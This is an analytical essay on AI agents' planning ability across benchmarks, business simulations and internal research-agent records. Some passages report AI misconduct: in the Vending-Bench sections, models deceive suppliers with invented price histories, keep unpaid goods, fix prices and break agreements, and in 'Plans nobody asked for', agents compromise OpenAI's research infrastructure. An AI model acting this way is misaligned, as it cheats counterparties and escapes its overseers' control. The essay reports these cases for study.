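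An agent that succeeds at debugging must keep track of what it has tried and change course when a repair fails. Its success is evidence that it can carry out and revise plans, evidence that one-shot Blocksworld tests can't provide. It's weaker evidence of foresight, because an agent can also succeed at debugging through trial and error.

METR's tasks give agents many opportunities to try again, because very few of them penalize a single mistake. Even an unreliable planner does much better when it can retry, as GPT-4 did on Blocksworld when a program checked its attempts. A coding agent rarely has a perfect checker, but it can run its program and see whether it crashes. In contrast, the agents that Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tested mostly failed when a single impossible action ended the attempt, although those were weaker models.

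Agents probably don't rely on trial and error alone. METR says they are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, and that they often write code in one go while people build it in stages. The parts of a program have to fit together, so a model that writes code this way must either take later parts into account as it writes the earlier ones or follow a familiar design.

The length of a task is also a poor guide to how much planning it needs. Cotra argues that a one-hour job, such as debugging a failing test, is almost impossible to divide among several people because each action depends on the one before. A month-long job can usually be split up, and a project that takes years nearly always should be divisible. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might complete much larger projects, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the pieces.

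Much of the planning in a long project is deciding how to divide it. Cotra doubts that this will always be easy, and suggests that splitting a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without understanding the whole might take two months. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), work that would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on jobs like these, compared with about 12 hours on METR's tasks, which are described less precisely. A compiler, for example, has to follow the published rules of a programming language, which determine much of what the agent must build.

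In July 2026, METR tested agents on a more open-ended task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, and that most of that time went on ideas that failed.

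METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on a record from March 2026. It estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent improvements were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

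The agents could measure their progress precisely and retry until the budget ran out, so the setting still favoured trial and error. But each experiment used up part of the budget, which made it important to choose promising ideas. METR has found in other tests too that agents do well on small budgets and fall behind people as budgets and difficulty grow. The human cost estimate is very uncertain, and models released since July may do much better.

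## Simulated businesses, games and unfamiliar environments

METR's coding tasks usually let an agent recover from a mistake. In business, a bad contract may look fine for weeks and show a loss only after the money is gone. Several research groups have built simulations in which early choices have delayed effects and the agent has to infer some of the rules from the results of its actions.

### A startup with dishonest clients

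*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent picks tasks from a market, assigns employees to them and has to finish each one by a deadline. If it's late, it loses reputation and pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward. Repeated work for one client builds that client's trust, which can halve the work in its later tasks, but it slightly lowers other clients' trust. Every completed task permanently raises the pay of everyone who worked on it. An agent that always takes the best-paid task can therefore end up with rising wages and no client that trusts it.

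About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their tasks, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. These clients offer good money, so the agent can identify them only from its record of failures. It also has to write down what it learns, because it sees only the last 20 turns of its conversation and a page of its own notes.

Each model had three runs. Five models made a profit on average, but only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, consistently finished ahead of the starting sum. The table shows these three and four of the others:

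| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Notes written per 100 turns | Average tasks open at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $103,000 | 2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
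| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

In one run, Sonnet worked out on turn 7 that a task is feasible only if the work required, divided by the staff's combined speed, is less than the time available. It had also made a rule to do one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four tasks without checking any of them, and this decision set the pattern for the rest of the year.

This matters because employees with several tasks divide their time between them. Suppose the staff can do 300 units of work a day, and each of four tasks needs 900 units within seven working days of accepting it, roughly as in the simulation's default settings. An agent that accepts the tasks one after another spends three days on each and finishes all four on time. If it accepts all four at once, each gets 75 units a day and takes 12 days, so all four are late.

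Sonnet kept taking on too much work, and at one point had 16 tasks open. It failed 17 tasks in that run, and 41% of them would have succeeded if all eight employees had worked on them. Its notes still listed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

The instructions contributed to the problem. He and colleagues told every model to run several tasks at once when possible, and to start a second one before moving the clock forward, though they also explained that this divides employees' time. Opus and GPT-5.4 had the same instructions but took on far fewer tasks at once.

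Other models failed in different ways. Grok correctly predicted that its money would run out within a month, but with six days left it accepted a task from a client for whom it had never completed one. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn and failed all 12 tasks it accepted from dishonest clients. Opus usually had a list of dishonest clients by about turn 25, but it still accepted a task from one of them in August of its weakest run, which ended with $750,000.

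Half the models accepted dishonest clients' tasks more often than if they had chosen at random. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to dishonest clients, but only 14 runs ended in bankruptcy and no whole number out of 14 comes to 47%, so the figure may refer to failed tasks. Many of the other failures came from assigning too few employees or the wrong ones. The agents could look up exactly how much work a task needed and how fast each person worked, so these were mistakes of arithmetic or attention.

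He et al. call note-taking the strongest predictor of success, but notes help only if the model acts on them. Sonnet took notes more often than GLM-5 but went bankrupt twice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is the most surprising, because the model had rivalled the best classical planners on PDDL tasks but went bankrupt in two of its three runs here. It wrote down almost nothing and rarely if ever checked a task's details before accepting it. Unlike a PDDL task, YC-Bench leaves out some of the rules, so a model first has to recognise that it needs to gather and keep information, and skill at solving fully described problems doesn't guarantee that it will.

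### Running a shop for months

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep to a consistent strategy when they run a simulated supermarket. The store sells 96 products, each available from five suppliers. It starts with a budget of 30,000 and pays 600 a day in rent. Seven models tried to keep it open for 180 days, and the paper reports only each model's best run.

Even so, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted the full 180 days, and both ended with less than they started with (about 24,400 and 10,100). Four of the other five closed within 73 days. The researchers' handwritten policy, which used no language model, finished with about 131,500.

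This policy had an unfair advantage because it could read data that the simulator hid from the models. But some of its lead came from handling more products: 38 a day, compared with between one and eight for the models. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most attentive model, took no action on about a third of the products that were selling best or had run out.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack a consistent long-run policy. They measured, among other things, how often an agent returned within a week to a product it had acted on. The handwritten policy did so 99% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 73% and GPT-5.5 44%. But GPT-5.5 ended with more than twice DeepSeek's net worth, so this measure is a poor guide to how good a strategy is.

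The models' choice of suppliers is better evidence that they struggle with delayed effects. An agent sees a supplier's price immediately, but poor quality shows up later, as returned goods and bad reviews. Across all runs, the models chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one 22% of the time. An agent could also make bad decisions after looking up the relevant information. GPT-5.5 consulted every relevant kind of information before 97% of its orders and price changes, but its prices were still about 18% away from the researchers' estimate of the most profitable ones.

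Researchers at Princeton found similar weaknesses with CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. The agent can't see how satisfied its customers are or what they would pay, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, a simple set of rules with no AI beat nearly all the models. Such rules can't form a new strategy, so many of the models probably lost more because they were inconsistent or made expensive mistakes than because they lacked brilliant ideas.

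Models do better with a vending machine. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by e-mail, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even good ones can go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. These are some of the average final balances as of September 2026, including three from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

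| Model | Final balance | Share of the $63,000 estimated for a strong human strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |

The human figure comes from Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong strategy could make in a year. Andon Labs calculated it as $206 a day for 302 days, rather than measuring how much a person made running the machine. The estimate shows that there is plenty of room for better play in the simulation, but not how well an ordinary person would do. The record has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

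### Rivals at the same location

None of these tests includes other players who are also planning. A well-known test that does is Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in 2022, but it combined a language model with separate software for strategic reasoning, so its success is weak evidence about how well language models plan on their own.

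More recent evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run vending machines next to each other. Inc. Russia described six games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. In one, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost them $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus matched the lower price, and Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

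Sol's move shows some foresight, since the agreement helped Sol only by keeping the others' prices up. But the advantage lasted one night, and Sol lost an agreement that had given every seller 65 cents a bottle. Opus made more elaborate plans. It began selling goods wholesale to its rivals, offering discounts to those who charged the retail prices it wanted and threatening those who refused with a price war. It also agreed to minimum prices while already planning to undercut them. Over the six games, Opus broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

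All three models recognised that they were in a simulation. Six games are enough to show that such behaviour occurs but not to rank the models. In the next round, GPT-6 Sol won three of only four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. If the three models were equally good, one of them would win at least three games about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's clear lead in the single-player version is better evidence that it was the strongest.

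### Finding a route through 1,665 tools

Agents at work often have more tools than they can read about. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 retail tasks in an environment with 1,665 tools, each of which takes some kinds of information and returns others. To find out about a refund, for instance, an agent might first have to use a customer's details to find an order number. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for them as it works out a solution, using either the information it has or the information it needs. The shortest solutions take between five and nine tool calls.

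Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63%, GPT-5.4 52% and GPT-5.4 Mini 3%. Across the ten models, those that solved more tasks tended to search backwards from the answer more often, with a correlation of 0.80. Working backwards was also the easy way to solve the path-star graph. Liu and colleagues limited the models' output to 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

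The researchers then disabled some of the tools, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Some disabled tools returned an error message, and others returned nonsense, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. Others did something related to what the agent needed, but different. GPT-5.4's score fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11% when that route was the longest one. The nonsense answers hurt performance the most, because the agent had no indication that a tool had failed.

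In 72% of its failures on the original tasks, GPT-5.4 made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. Before 78% of the wrong turns in failed attempts, the models analysed had already found a tool that would have helped, so finding tools wasn't the main problem. When tools were disabled, telling the models to keep looking after a wrong answer raised most scores by less than five percentage points. GPT-4 had gained far more from retries on ordinary Blocksworld, where it knew all the rules and only its plan was wrong.

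In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions that required several look-ups in databases or documents. The models did about as well when they wrote a complete plan at the start, and revised it only after a step failed, as when they chose one step at a time. Planning in advance also used a third to a half as many tokens. But this method depends on visible failures, so the agent won't be prompted to revise its plan when a tool returns nonsense without an error.

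### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but it isn't told what the actions do or how to win. It has to work out the rules by trying actions and seeing which cells change, and guess the goal, before it can plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent that solves a game by long trial and error earns little credit.

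The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), reported that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

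Both of Astra's results come from the same model, so the 30-point difference is mostly due to the setup, and the standard score understates what the model can do with suitable support. How much credit the model deserves for the perfect score depends on what the adaptation did. If it only let the model keep its reasoning from one turn to the next, which GPT-5 couldn't do when it failed every 8-puzzle, the model was still doing the planning. If it included advice on how to approach such games, whoever wrote the advice deserves some of the credit. The fair comparison between the two models is on the standard setup, where Fable 5.2 was ahead.

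Scores on the standard setup rose from under 1% to more than 70% within eight months. Developers may have trained their models on similar games during that time. Even so, the March scores are out of date as proof that models can't cope with unfamiliar rules.

Setups matter less in some other tests. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM-5.2 everyday office and study tasks. Its score rose from 0.771 to 0.821 when the harness also divided each task into parts and checked the final result, but the average task took almost twice as long. They left the harness's memory system on throughout because without it the agent lost track of its work or ran out of room and couldn't finish. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and harness as one of the main unsolved measurement problems in research on long tasks.

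### Recipes, luck and real customers

A model can do well in a business simulation by following a simple recipe. Gemini 3 Flash nearly doubled its money in YC-Bench by repeating four commands, without learning which clients to avoid. The best models did learn this, but their instructions included a warning that some clients were unreliable and directions on where to look for patterns of failure. A developer could also train a model on an open simulation like YC-Bench until it learned the recipe, much as a model can learn to unstack and rebuild towers in Blocksworld.

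Some strategies work only because the simulation makes dishonesty too easy. In Vending-Bench, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get discounts, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier might check the figures, stop deliveries or sue. If the simulation doesn't penalise such behaviour realistically, a higher balance partly comes from dishonesty that would fail elsewhere.

Small numbers of runs also make the rankings unreliable. Opus 4.6 beat GLM-5 by about $60,000 on average in YC-Bench, but one of its three runs ended with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.5 million. More runs could easily change the order of the two models. A model with a 50% chance of bankruptcy in each run would still survive all three one time in eight. On Vending-Bench, Opus 5.5 scored about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but this doesn't establish that it is worse at business, because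 the margin of error on Opus 5's score alone is $2,094.

An arbitrary setting can also change the result. When He and colleagues let models see the last 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's average final funds rose by 123% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 27%, but GPT-5.4 did worse. Every model they tested this way eventually did worse as the visible history grew. PlanBench-XL's ranking is more dependable because each model attempted 327 separate tasks, and its gap between 77% and 63% is far too large to be due to chance.

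Neither YC-Bench nor RetailBench includes results from people, so a bankruptcy rate of two in three is hard to interpret. Many capable people might also go bankrupt on their first attempt at an unfamiliar game. ARC-AGI-3 is much better in this respect because people played the same games.

Real customers would solve the problem of the trusting simulator. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, had models invent and run businesses with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

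| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. All 15 businesses lost money, so Astra's forecast was correct for those 77 hours. But new businesses normally spend money before they earn any, and three days is too short to show whether Claude's 11 sales would have led to a profit.

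## What agents do in real research work

Andon Labs gave its agents real customers, but only for 77 hours. AI companies have longer records, because their own researchers now hand much of their daily work to agents. OpenAI published two reports on this in September and November 2026, and Google released similar figures in October. These tasks were work that researchers wanted done, rather than tests.

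### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day to write code, run experiments and track down faults. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that acts as a judge, to decide whether the agents had done what researchers asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time each would take a person. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and left out any point on its trend based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

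Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours work that is easy to check. A program either runs or crashes, but it may take months to find out whether an experiment was worth running.

The November report used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

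EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents. Even with the same agents, success would rise if researchers learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, and it would fall if they trusted agents with harder jobs. For example, if an agent completes 90% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones, its overall success rate drops from 78% to 54% when routine tasks go from 80% of requests to 40%.

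The second effect seems more likely to dominate, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a human removes only part of the problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that finishes about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided can meet that definition only because the definition allows human direction and doesn't require a particular success rate.

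### Which jobs agents finish alone

Success between August and mid-October depended heavily on the kind of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest from OpenAI:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
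| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Monitoring can go on for days, but it consists largely of separate checks for whether anything has gone wrong since the last one, so it needs little planning, like METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. To launch a run, the agent has to get the code, data, settings and hardware to work together, and a mistake can waste a lot of computing time. The gap between 79% and 35% is what one would expect if agents were worse at planning than at monitoring.

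The ranking reflects more than planning, though. Inference code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so agents may fail at it because they lack specialised knowledge. The differences between broader categories are smaller. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

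### Who decides what to do

In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. If that share still held in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, agents and researchers together would have completed more than 70%. This estimate is rough because the two reports used different methods, but a little human help may let agents complete many more tasks.

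A count of interventions doesn't show how much of the planning the agent did, because supplying a missing password and suggesting an entirely new approach each count as one intervention. An agent that only needed a password still did the planning, but a researcher who had to suggest a new approach did the hardest part of it.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the tokens the agents wrote.

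That is weaker evidence than it sounds. A researcher can abandon a project in one sentence, while carrying it out may take thousands of lines of code, so planning would account for few tokens even if agents did all the planning. The measure also depends on which tasks people chose to delegate. An agent that works out the order of steps in a coding task is also planning, but its output would probably be counted as code.

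The researchers' own accounts are more informative. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes what they said about two models that OpenAI released in September and November. The researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

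For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections, and credit for an idea that emerged from a conversation is hard to divide. Still, the change in pretraining happened within about two months, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. That preference makes sense even if the agent never chooses a research direction, because a researcher with good ideas may mostly need help carrying them out.

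OpenAI's records can't show what would happen if researchers delegated the high-level planning as well. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test, in which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

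The two agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When they reviewed their own work and found serious problems, they added caveats to the results. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their API budget unspent.

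Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. But the agents' logs show, independently of the reviews, that the agents didn't switch to a better plan even though they had time, money and a correct diagnosis of many of the problems.

### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Ramez Naam argues that records of real use discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He estimates that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, compared with about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and some failures come from broken tools.

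The Google figure uses data from a single period, released with the model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, but it also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

Naam compares these times with a projection from METR's time horizons, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index. Extending that trend gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the Google figure.

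Part of this gap may come from the projection. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was about four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one. These are different models, and later ones would probably score higher than Mythos Preview, but even a 15-fold gap is large.

### What could explain the gap

The people being compared may work at very different speeds. METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, while a researcher at OpenAI may have written the program that needs fixing. Naam accepts that an expert could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a 16-minute job there might take one of METR's testers 160 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Ten is the upper end, so the difference in speed probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

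The two measurements also define success differently. METR gives an agent clear instructions and usually scores the result with software. At a company, a request may leave out something a colleague would know, and in the November figures any human help meant the agent hadn't succeeded alone. These differences make real work look harder. But OpenAI's classifier could also miss faults. TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

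Even among well-defined tasks, how long a task takes people is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for AI. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay from Epoch AI, made this point when the best systems could do roughly hour-long tasks half the time on METR's suite. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the best systems solved only a little over 40% of tasks, though people needed a median of 112 seconds per task. A time horizon measured on one benchmark is therefore unlikely to hold for every kind of work.

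Naam's choice of an 80% success rate matters too, particularly for his claim that real-world progress is much slower than the charts predict. The following estimates come from drawing a logistic curve like METR's through the midpoints of OpenAI's two time bands:

| Estimated horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

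Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% estimates are for tasks far shorter than either band, so they are very rough. The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since his includes the upward adjustment. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131 days that METR found for models released since 2023, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. METR's own results showed the same pattern between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

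One explanation is that some requests can't succeed whatever their length, which would lower the 80% horizon much as faulty tasks would in METR's suite. Better planning would then raise the 50% horizon long before it substantially raised the 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for such requests, and he says uncertainty about its size doesn't much change his conclusions.

If the gap between benchmark results and real work stayed constant, real work would follow the benchmark trend with a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or less than two years at the 131-day rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, already considered that its measurements might be off by a factor of ten. Todd, in *The most important graph in AI*, notes that METR found messier tasks harder for AI but saw similar improvement on them over time.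 Naam replies, in effect, that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures fit Todd's view at a 50% success rate and Naam's at 80%.

Naam is right that a nine-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an agent can be relied on to finish a day's work. His figures are much less convincing as a measure of how well agents plan, because they also reflect missing context, faulty tools and unclear requests.

Agents with short horizons can still speed up research, since people can discard failed attempts. By October, about two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Infobae reports that after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending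 and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

### Plans nobody asked for

In some incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, agents pursued multi-step courses of action that nobody had asked for. In July of that year, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

In such cases, the agent did something nobody wanted, so it must have found at least some of the steps itself. When an agent finishes an assigned task, by contrast, the researcher's instructions may have supplied much of the plan. The unwanted actions also took place in a real computer system, where no one had given the agent a complete list of the permitted actions and their effects.

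But an agent can reach a surprising result by trying one thing after another, without planning the whole sequence. It may also be pursuing its assigned task too persistently, without adopting a new long-term goal. And companies disclose the attempts that made progress, so these cases don't show how often similar attempts failed after a step or two.

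## Whether strategic planning lags behind scientific and linguistic skill

In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They also lost money in all 15 businesses that Andon Labs had them run. Because of contrasts like this, many people say that models are much better at science and language than at strategy.

The claim is that models compare less well with capable people at choosing and revising a course of action in an open world than at solving scientific problems or writing. A model could lag in this sense even if it got better at strategy every month or was already better at it than most people.

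### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between strategic planning and scientific or linguistic skill needs human scores for both. Open problems in mathematics provide a rough human baseline because people have failed to solve them, although only a few specialists may have tried some of the more obscure ones. Most of the business simulations have no human scores.

A fair comparison also requires giving people and agents the same time and money. An agent may beat a person who has an hour but lose to the same person given a month. When METR compared people and agents at equal spending, the agents fell behind as the budget grew.

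Strategy is even harder to score. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals may change while people work, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Waiting for the outcome doesn't fully solve this, because luck strongly affects outcomes. Suppose a good strategist's ventures succeed 60% of the time and an average one's 50%. A standard statistical test would need nearly 400 ventures from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas one valid proof is enough to establish that a theorem is true.

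Researchers therefore often ask experts to rate the model's strategy, or check whether it matches what experts would have chosen. Both methods are much quicker, but a model can get a perfect score while repeating the experts' mistakes, and can lose points for finding a better strategy than theirs.

### Is a long proof a plan?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

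Finding a proof fits the definition of classical planning quite well. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the state is the list of statements still to be proved, the actions are the permitted steps of reasoning, and the goal is an empty list. Lean is the external verifier. A mathematician who decides to prove an intermediate result first, because the theorem will follow from it, is choosing a subgoal. OpenAI's model was given only one prompt, so it must have made most of these choices itself.

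These results are strong evidence of planning, but mathematics lacks one of the main difficulties of ordinary planning. In the Sussman anomaly, achieving one part of the goal got in the way of the other, whereas a mathematical result stays proved whatever the mathematician does next. A bad approach wastes time, but it doesn't use up limited fuel or alert a competitor, as a bad move elsewhere might. Mathematics is hard because there is no limit to the number of intermediate results one could try to prove, and nearly all of them are useless.

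The length of a proof is a poor measure of how much planning it took. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nearly all of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, much as a valid Blocksworld plan can be far longer than it needs to be.

The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. That is an impressive result in mathematics, where a checker can identify the failures and they harm nobody. A company that bet its future on a strategist with the same success rate would almost certainly go bankrupt before the first success. The mathematical results therefore benefit greatly from being able to discard failures, though the 9% figure doesn't show that the model would be a bad strategist, because these problems were exceptionally hard.

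People also chose the problems, so the model didn't have to decide which questions were worth answering. That is often the most important decision in strategic work.

### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

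Reports of the design task seem to conflict. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The grades are the better guide because they are METR's own words, and they suggest that the best designs were borderline rather than useless. Both statements could still be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its researchers would want to run.

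Designing an evaluation is fairly close to strategic planning. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to within one or two years. A designer therefore has to predict what future models will be able to do, and also anticipate how a model might score well without doing the work. The results of these decisions may not be clear for a long time.

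The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor planning can't explain this result, because the task has no sequence of actions, no rival and no delayed consequence. The models may lack good judgment about questions with no agreed way to check the answer, and their strategy may suffer because it needs a lot of that judgment.

Neither task cleanly compares strategy with science. A "bar" is a standard of quality, which differs from the score of people given the same brief and time. In the philosophy task, people set the standard and were also the competition. However, the rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year is evidence against a fixed limit. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

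### Forecasters, investors and crisis teams

Researchers can score forecasting more fairly than any other part of strategy, because they can eventually check each forecast against what happened. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with the general public and with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

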